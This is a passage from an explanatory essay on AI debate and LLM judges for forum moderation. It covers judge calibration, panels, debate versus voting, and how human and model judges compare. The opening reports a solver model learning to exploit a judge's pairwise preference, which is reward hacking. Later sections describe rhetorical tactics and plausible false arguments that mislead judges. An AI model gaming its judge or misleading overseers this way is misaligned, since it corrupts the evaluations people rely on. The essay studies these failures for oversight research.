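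Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The solver learned to exploit this comparison even faster than it learned to exploit a verdict on a single solution. Anyone who trains debaters on a judge's choice between two rationales should therefore keep checking that judge against known labels.

### From checkable answers to labels such as "harmful"

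An input that makes a program fail proves that the program is wrong, and a judge can often confirm the failure in a few steps. Some disputes about a post can be checked in a similar way. For example, a debater can quote the price in the tomato post, and the judge can find it there. But whether a joke is harmful enough to remove depends on how much harm the moderators allow. Debaters can tell the judge about that standard only if they have seen evidence of it, such as the moderators' past decisions, and the forum could give those decisions to the judge directly.

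The results with a critic that is free to agree or object also don't transfer directly to debaters with assigned sides. An objection from the Qwen critic was informative because the critic rarely objected to a correct program. A debater assigned to call a post harmful does so for every post, so its objection is no evidence either way, and the judge can use only the content of its argument. A forum could use a free critic instead by having a strong model label each post and a second copy of the model agree or disagree. It could then compare the judge's verdicts with the strong model's labels.

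False arguments may also be harder to catch. On the puzzles, critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of cases, but on code they did so in 3.0% to 10.7%. Elasky and colleagues think this is because false arguments about code are more plausible. A false rule for a puzzle conflicts with examples the judge can see, while a false account of what a program does can convince a judge that isn't running it. Claims about what a phrase implies, or how readers will take it, are probably more like those about code, because the judge can't test them and the post may fit the harmless and harmful readings equally well.

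## Confidence, repeated runs, panels and disputed labels

A judge that is right on 85% of posts can still be wrong about the tomato post, so a moderator can't tell from its accuracy whether to trust that one verdict. It may help to look at the judge's confidence, whether it gives the same verdict on a second run, and whether other judges agree.

### Checking a judge's confidence

To check calibration, the forum needs posts with known labels. It groups the judge's verdicts by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. Here is an invented example with 200 posts:

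| Confidence | Posts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 40 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.80 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.90 | 100 | 0.96 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

This judge is overconfident in every group. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of posts:

(40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.08) / 200 = 0.08.

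The confidence is still useful, because the judge makes more mistakes when it is less sure. Suppose moderators label the posts with the lowest confidence and get 95% of them right:

| Posts sent to moderators | Judge's accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy if the posts sent were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 40, with confidence below 0.70 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
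| 100, with confidence below 0.90 | 88.0% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The real gain would probably be smaller, since posts that are hard for the judge may also be hard for moderators.

This kind of referral needs more than good calibration. If 90% of posts are ordinary, a judge that always answers "not advertising" with a confidence of 0.90 has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for every post and so can't be used to choose which ones to check. The Brier score does reflect this problem. It is the average of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the correct label. The constant judge scores 0.09, compared with 0 for a judge that is always right and fully confident.

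Calibration also varies with the material. Among the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested on chatbot answers, Solar Decide was 90% confident on average but right on only 67% of one set. Kev 4B was right on 99% of an easier set but still had a calibration error of 0.20. At that accuracy, the error must come mostly from underconfidence. Better-calibrated models were not less biased.

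In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge stated the probability that answer A was better than answer B for 490 pairs:

| Stated probability for A | Average | Share of pairs that A won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% |

When the judge's stated probability that A would win was between 0.2 and 0.8, A won about half the time, so only the extreme values were informative. The judge's token probabilities were less accurate, differing from A's actual win rate by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 for the stated probabilities. In the lowest group, the token probabilities averaged 0.03, but A won 31% of the pairs. A designer with access to token probabilities should therefore compare them with stated probabilities before relying on them.

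LLM judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) both describe the problem as widespread, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues was also overconfident. Among verdicts accepted at a confidence cutoff of 0.90, far more than 10% may therefore be wrong.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead uses labelled examples to set the cutoff, so that at most a chosen share of the verdicts it keeps are wrong. It averages the judge's probabilities over both orders and measures the uncertainty of the average. With a limit of 10%, the error rate was 9.7–9.9%, and the method kept up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. The limit is guaranteed only if new items resemble the labelled ones, so errors could exceed it on the forum when advertisers change their methods.

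The debaters' confidence can't stand in for the judge's, because debaters overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen had debaters privately estimate their chance of winning after each speech. The two sides' estimates should add up to 100%, but in 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides put their chance at 75% or more. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speech to 83% after the last.

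### Running the same judge again

Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's verdicts vary by chance. The five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated their verdicts on 91–98% of the harder pairs. Six of the eight typed decision models did so on more than 99.7%. One of these six, Clef Flash, repeated every verdict but was right on only about 65% of the pairs. Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Prasad and Nguyen's AI jurors sometimes reached different verdicts on an identical debate, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell who had won without human experts.

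Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight judges from two model families in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On LLMBar, where one of two answers is always better, the flip rate after swapping the answers was 0.320 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 0.117 and 0.147 for four releases of the stronger MiniMax M2. The newest of these releases had the highest flip rate of the four. Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, partly because high accuracy limits how many verdicts can flip.

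Yang and colleagues also took votes among copies of one judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy was 0.463 with one copy, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, a total gain of about eight pairs out of 419.

Independent votes are usually much better than a single vote, but not here. If each of three independent votes is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

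If each vote is right with probability 0.463, a majority of three independent votes is right with probability 0.445, and a majority of five with probability 0.431. Accuracy falls because voting favors the more likely answer, and this judge was wrong slightly more often than right. The copies therefore did a little better than independent votes would have. But the judge's accuracy was so close to chance that its results are weak evidence about a usable judge.

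How much extra copies of a judge help depends on the correlation between their errors. Yang and colleagues estimated this correlation on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that all copies are right or wrong together. It was 0.944–0.972 for the Qwen judges and 0.664–0.706 for the MiniMax ones. In their formula, each item has its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the average chance, *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1 and *ρ* is the correlation. When *ρ* is near 1, nearly every item has a chance close to 0 or 1, so extra copies usually repeat the first vote.

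For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives:

| Copies | Independent errors | Correlation 0.68 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

The formula was off by a median of 0.008 for the real panels on LLMBar, while the assumption of independence was off by 0.078. Voting among copies of a judge removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads a post the same way every time.

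### Panels of different models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether different models make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

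*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of judges with the same error rates but independent votes would have been right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Choosing the best member requires labelled items, but a forum that has them may be able to use that member alone.

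Using judges from different companies helped little. The two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that only a minority of the 100 people chose. But the overlap was nearly as large on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was worth 2.67 votes on those items. Disputed labels therefore explain only a small part of the overlap.

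The panel was still more accurate when all nine judges agreed (90.9%) than when they didn't (63.1%). A forum could send the split cases to moderators, although in this test that would have been 68% of the items. It should not treat unanimity as proof, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items. Independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

Other panels show a similar overlap, with mixed effects on accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The AI panels of Carro and colleagues started from higher accuracy when their members differed.

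None of these figures comes from judges reading two opposing rationales. Those judges' errors could overlap more, because one persuasive false rationale can mislead the whole panel. Having the debaters write new rationales for each judge would remove that common cause, but it would take more compute.

Judges can also discuss the case with one another. In *SLMJury*, every discussion setup was less accurate than its strongest member alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points. Yang and colleagues saw much larger changes when they paired a weak judge with a strong one, but Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 0.897 on LLMBar, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 0.900. The software also recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first verdict, and did not log how often this happened. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from later rounds correcting unreadable answers.

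### Debate against a majority vote

A debate uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair test gives the extra computation to the direct answers as well. Suppose the rule and post have 150 words together, each rationale has 100, and every judge or direct answerer writes 100 words of reasoning. If reading a word costs a fifth as much as writing one, a direct answer costs as much as writing 130 words. The debate costs as much as writing 430. It should therefore compete with a majority vote of three direct answers, or of about five if the judge reads the rationales in both orders. (The word counts and prices are invented.)

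The claim-checking study by He and colleagues makes a similar comparison. When GPT-4o had evidence, it did better after a debate than in a vote of three, but it did worse when it had none.

Other tests of judges leave the question open. Elasky and colleagues controlled for computation by adding a second defended solution, which is not the same as a vote. *VeRA* (2026) reports that, on 195 candidate answers to reasoning problems, debate reduced the number of wrong answers accepted per run from 24.7 to 3.0 and the number of right answers rejected from 27.7 to 21.0. But the debates used up to 25 model calls for each candidate, while the single GPT-5.2 judge used one.

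Most direct comparisons concern group discussion, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own:

- Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer seven sets of questions.
- Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models in September, with nine answers for each method.
- *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer the attributes of products, with ten calls for each method.

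The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Study and model | One answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 |

Choi and colleagues' vote was more accurate than debate, and it needed less compute because it used only the five initial answers. However, Qwen's result depends heavily on one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%. Llama's vote still beat debate by more than two points when the arithmetic test was excluded.

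Ferreira and colleagues' average covers four tasks, and voting was clearly better than debate on only one of them, commonsense questions, by 2.3 points. On a fifth task, writing biographies, 64.6% of the checkable claims were correct in the independent answers and 55.6% after debate. Both methods produced about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models kept rereading one another's answers. Debate initially trailed by 1.8 points, but the researchers then noticed that long transcripts were exceeding the models' input limits. Fixing this reduced the difference to about zero.

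*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate and voting gave many different answers, but many of the gains and losses cancelled out, so debate did only slightly better overall. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that, for small models, discussion used 2.1–3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy correct its own work, with equal or lower accuracy.

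Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion may not help. They represent a model's belief as a weight for each answer, and each answer the model receives adds one to the matching weight. Suppose every model gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. If a model receives five answers, on average three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the belief is still 0.6. A particular group can move toward either answer, but the average belief in the right one doesn't change.

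In this derivation, the models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. That may describe copies of a small model fairly well, but a judge between two rationales is supposed to use those reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that such a judge can't beat a vote.

Whether voting over repeated runs or judging opposing rationales works better probably depends on the type of mistake the model makes. Voting is effective and takes little compute when mistakes are random, as they are for small models doing arithmetic. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting cannot help, but a rationale that points out the missed detail might. A forum can find out which kind of mistake its direct judge makes by running it five times on a few hundred labelled posts.

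### When people disagree about the label

Every measure of accuracy so far depends on each item having one correct label. Suppose ten moderators vote 10 to 0 that one post is an advertisement and 6 to 4 that another is. The forum records "advertising" for both, and a judge that has to choose a label may do the same. The records then don't show that the second post was disputed.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied how five models handle questions without a consensus. They collected ten sets of questions with two defensible answers, such as whether there are parallel universes or whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each model worked in several roles:

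- As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a judge, it compared a short case for each answer and could declare a tie.
- In a debate, two copies argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

They also asked GPT-4o the questions without mentioning a neutral option. The table shows how often it stayed neutral, in percent.

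| Questions | Answerer, no neutral option mentioned | Answerer, neutral option | Judge of two short cases | Judge after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | 89 | 97 | 22 | 63 |
| Public controversies | 78 | 94 | 18 | 28 |
| Unsolved questions | 31 | 80 | 2 | 27 |
| Moral dilemmas | 30 | 84 | 39 | 30 |
| Ambiguous explanations of events | 8 | 26 | 2 | 20 |

GPT-4o chose the neutral option much more often when the prompt mentioned it, especially for unsolved questions and moral dilemmas. It could apparently recognize many of these disputes but often picked a side when the prompt offered no alternative.

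The judges picked a side far more often than the answerers, even though they could declare a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku called 90% of public controversies debatable as an answerer, but declared a tie in only 11% of debates about them. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which was neutral on ambiguous explanations 10% of the time as an answerer but 59% of the time after a debate.

Radharapu and colleagues go somewhat too far in interpreting these results as a loss of neutrality, because calling two texts tied is different from calling the question debatable. A judge asked which case is more helpful, accurate and detailed can prefer the better-written one without taking a side on the question. But a debate classifier turns that preference into a label, so the result is still a problem for this design. The judge's prompt should include a separate question about whether the rule and the evidence settle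 the case.

The study cannot show how often models choose a neutral option when a question has a clear answer, because all its questions were chosen for being disputed. A model that always answered "debatable" would get a perfect neutrality score. The forum would need to test the option on clear posts too, because a judge that calls half of them unclear saves moderators little work.

The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the spread of human answers on three kinds of question. Judges that compared both cases at once were further from the human spread than judges that scored each case separately. Disagreement within a panel is also only a rough guide to human disagreement. In Kohli's test, the correlation between the two was 0.30, so a panel can easily be unanimous on a question that divides people.

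The majority label is also a weak standard of accuracy for disputed items. If 60% of moderators would call a post an advertisement, a random group of five has a 32% chance of producing the opposite majority. The same verdict by the judge could therefore count as right or wrong depending on which moderators labelled the post.

If half the forum's test posts are clear to everyone and the other half split moderators 60 to 40, a typical moderator would match the majority view on 80% of the posts. A judge that always predicted the majority view would score 100% without necessarily understanding the disputed posts better than the moderators. A judge that scored 78% might be making serious mistakes on clear posts or just siding with the minority on disputed ones.

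The forum can distinguish these cases by reporting accuracy separately for clear and disputed posts. It can also keep the moderators' vote counts and compare them with the judge's probability. On the post that split moderators 6 to 4, a probability of 0.60 for "advertising" matches their votes much better than 0.99, although both give the same label.

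## How human judges compare

When two rationales don't improve a model judge's accuracy, either the rationales lack what a judge needs or the model fails to use it. Testing people on the same kind of rationales helps distinguish these explanations. People may also read the rationales in practice, for example when a moderator decides on a flagged post.

### Memes and reading passages

Lin and colleagues included a small test with people in their meme study. Ten English speakers labelled 100 memes, half of them harmful, and were right 58.5% of the time on average. They then saw the same memes again with a rationale for each label, and their accuracy rose to 77.5%. (The second figure is slightly odd. If all ten people had labelled all 100 memes, the average would be a whole number of tenths, but the paper gives 77.52%.)

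The prompted model judges in the same study scored only 56–68% when given two rationales. They judged the full test sets instead of these 100 memes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rationales contained useful information that the models didn't use.

The 19-point gain may overstate how much the rationales helped, because everyone saw each meme twice. Some people may have understood a joke only on the second look. Others may have worked out, after reading many rationales, what the dataset counts as harmful. Lin and colleagues had no group that saw the memes twice without rationales, and no group that read a single neutral explanation. Showing each person every meme only once, with rationales for a random half, would have removed the effect of the second look.

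By contrast, two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer hard questions from QuALITY, a collection based on long passages. The papers are *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Carro and colleagues describe these debates as short and without full access to the information.

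The difference in material may explain the conflicting results. A reader can compare a rationale with a meme in seconds, and often needs only one piece of background. Checking a claim about a long passage takes much more work, and a short argument for the wrong answer can rely on selective quotes. Debate can still work for reading questions, since human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues, where software verified the quotations.

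### Claims on which people already have views

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In 448 sessions, a person questioned two GPT-4o debaters, and in another 448, a person questioned one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The table gives accuracy before and after the sessions, in percent.

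| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

The consultancy condition helps with the problem in the meme study. It also gave people a second chance to answer the same question, but their accuracy did not rise, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the seven-point gain from debate.

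Debate mainly helped people keep answers that were already right. People who started with the right answer abandoned it in 12–20% of debates, depending on how confident they had been, and in 27–41% of consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they abandoned the right one about half the time. People corrected wrong answers about equally often in the two conditions.

Human judges were overconfident in both conditions, but less so after a debate. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

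Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for skeptics. Both groups gained 7 points from debate, so the gap comes from consultancy, which hurt the mainstream group and helped the skeptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate particularly helps the mainstream group, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13 in a model that accounts for each person judging several claims).

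### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which few people have firm views, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them. In one pair, the true statement was that a European fusion experiment had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction.

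The October 2026 study had 507 participants, who each judged only one case. They first answered a general question, such as whether controlled fusion had been achieved on Earth, then chose between the two specific statements. About half held the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements in three rounds of up to 100 words per side, and the participants chose again.

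Some participants instead questioned a single consultant. Others read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether they had learned something more general.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
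| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of the 507 people. If debate had no effect, the 23 people who changed their answers would split as unevenly as 19 to 4 only about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues report *p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests they ran, so debate very probably improved these people's answers.

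The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Debate looks much better when measured by improvement, partly because its group happened to start ten points lower.

Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among those with the right belief rose from 62% to 70%. The result for related questions, 58.4%, points in the same direction but was not significantly above chance, so it is weak evidence that what people learn from a debate carries over.

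Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate. Confidence after a debate was somewhat useful for identifying correct verdicts. When Carro and colleagues included the people who later joined a group discussion, 61% of verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 28% of the total.

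### Model judges of the science debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. In one condition, the models answered without an assigned belief. In the other, a prompt gave each model the right general belief in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people. The figures show percent accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs |
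|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 63.1 → 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 44.2 → 39.8 |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068). It did fall significantly after consultancy, by almost eight points, so reading either kind of argument seems to have led it away from answers that were mostly right.

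Debate improved people's answers more than any model's, but every model except Gemma was more accurate than the people after the debate. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had less to gain from the debate. A forum choosing between a moderator and a model would care about the final accuracy, and on these questions GPT-5.2 would have been a much better judge than a random member of the public.

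With the three small models, the fault lay more clearly with the judge. They lost accuracy on debates that had helped people, and much of the loss came from position bias. Llama was right in 83% of debates when the true side's argument came first and in 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

The assigned beliefs make the starting points more equal, but they imitate human beliefs poorly. People who started with the wrong general belief gained 24 points. Given the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt contained instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 may have followed the first instruction more closely, in which case its score reflects how it follows prompts more than how it judges arguments.

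### Panels of people and panels of models

Voting worked better for people than it usually does for copies of a model. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

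The researchers assembled the groups afterwards from individual answers, so the members never met. In the three experiments behind these answers, about 59% of people were right after the debate. Three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the groups' accuracy. People bring different knowledge to a debate, so their errors may overlap less than those of the nine models in Kohli's panel.

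Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate. In another condition, 127 participants read a debate and then chatted with other judges for 3–10 minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the chat. Their confidence still rose from 66 to 71 during the chat. Among people who instead deliberated with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance.

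The model panels all had assigned beliefs, so their accuracy says little about an ordinary panel, but the differences between methods are informative:

- With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, a change that could be chance.
- When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.
- Seven copies fell slightly during discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while panels of seven drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

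In panels of three copies of the same model, discussion mostly spread the majority view. When consensus was required, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5%. Mixed panels may have avoided this because their members reasoned differently. But those judges also received different personas, with attributes such as religion and political affiliation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any method.

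### Detective stories and altered styles

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can mislead people even when an opponent replies. In their October 2026 study, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. A correct choice earned 50 cents. In most debates, one side used one of four tactics:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to a point from the start of the debate
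- faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options
- legal or technical jargon
- extra length

Liu and colleagues found that the tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used the tactic and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The effect is half this difference, so moving a tactic from one side to the other changed about 17 verdicts in 100.

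The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for extra length. None was significant alone, and the study was too small to rank them. The estimate for length also reflects content as well as style, because the longer side gave an additional reason with supporting facts, and a judge who finds that more convincing is not necessarily biased.

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the altered side and moved none away from it. The rhetorical tactics that passed this test also influenced people, which should concern anyone who trains debaters against a model judge. Unselected rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect.

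Even when no tactic had been added to the debates, the judges performed at chance, with only 37 of 72 choosing the real culprit. They had not read the stories, whereas readers on the website that published the mysteries see the full text. On that site, all four culprits received more guilty votes than the rival suspects. Those readers chose among all the suspects and volunteered their votes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the debates left out or obscured useful clues.

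#### Whether the first speaker had an advantage

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a position effect and say that balancing the speaking order prevents confounding.

But the true side spoke first in every debate on two of the stories and second in every debate on the other two, and some stories were much easier than others. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analyzed, accuracy by story was:

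| Story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | 29% |

Judging by the questionnaire for the quarterback story and a participant's comment on the necklace story, the true side spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy. That order may have made them easier to judge, or they may have had better clues. Even if order made no difference, random assignment would put the true side first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported *p* below 0.001 depends on treating the 369 people as separate evidence about order, but the comparison rests on only four stories.

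A first-speaker advantage remains plausible, but to test it, the researchers would need to run each story in both orders.

#### Noticing the tactic

Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 88 correctly named the side whose style had been altered. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the tactic may have helped them resist it. But they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people may find bias more easily in a side they have just rejected. These 88 people were no more accurate than the rest, because half the tactics supported the true side, and resisting those led to mistakes.

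Confidence didn't predict accuracy either. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in the science debates. Those who knew detective stories well scored 42%, compared with 58% for those who didn't.

Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges to physical evidence, because people who cited it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. The difference mostly comes from the necklace story, in which the thief's pointed heels had marked the carpet. In that story, 85% of the people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. But the heel marks were the main evidence against the real thief, so anyone who found them convincing had already been persuaded by the side arguing for the correct answer. Telling people to look for physical evidence might still help, and a trial could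 test this by giving that instruction to a randomly chosen half of the judges.

### How often models and people agree

A model and a person can be similarly accurate without making similar decisions. After debates on the COVID-19 claims, the people tested by Rahman and colleagues were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%. When a model judged the same claims as a person, the two reached the same verdict in 67.9% of cases.

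They compare this figure with 50%, but two judges who are each right 70% of the time will often agree without having anything else in common. If their errors were independent, they would agree on

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%

of claims. The observed agreement is about ten points higher, so the model and the people found some of the same claims difficult but still disagreed on almost a third of them. A model that imitates a person's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for asking that person.

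Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other attributes. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. The model agreed with the matching participants 66.1% of the time, no more often than it had without personas.

Models and people can also disagree about what makes a rationale good. In the meme study, GPT-4 and ten human annotators rated both ChatGPT's explanations and short ones that people had written for an earlier dataset.

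| Quality | ChatGPT's, rated by GPT-4 | ChatGPT's, rated by people | Human-written, rated by GPT-4 | Human-written, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.98 | 3.95 | 2.36 | 3.96 |
| Soundness | 4.87 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| Conciseness | 3.19 | 3.12 | 4.07 | 4.30 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.82 | 3.76 | 2.64 | 2.78 |

GPT-4 rated 3,000 memes and the annotators only 50, so small differences between their ratings mean little, but the gap in readability is too large to dismiss. The annotators found the two kinds of explanation equally readable, while GPT-4 rated the human-written ones more than two and a half points lower. The human-written explanations averaged fewer than 14 words, and GPT-4 may have rated them lower for being short. A forum that wants explanations its members can read should therefore ask some members to rate them.

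People also rated ChatGPT's explanations as more persuasive than the human-written ones, by about a point. That is useful when the explanation supports the right label, as the explanations for these memes were meant to. A moderator who reads only the winning rationale is like the judges in consultancy, who became more confident without becoming more accurate. Showing the moderator the losing rationale too takes little extra reading and gives them a chance to notice a mistake.
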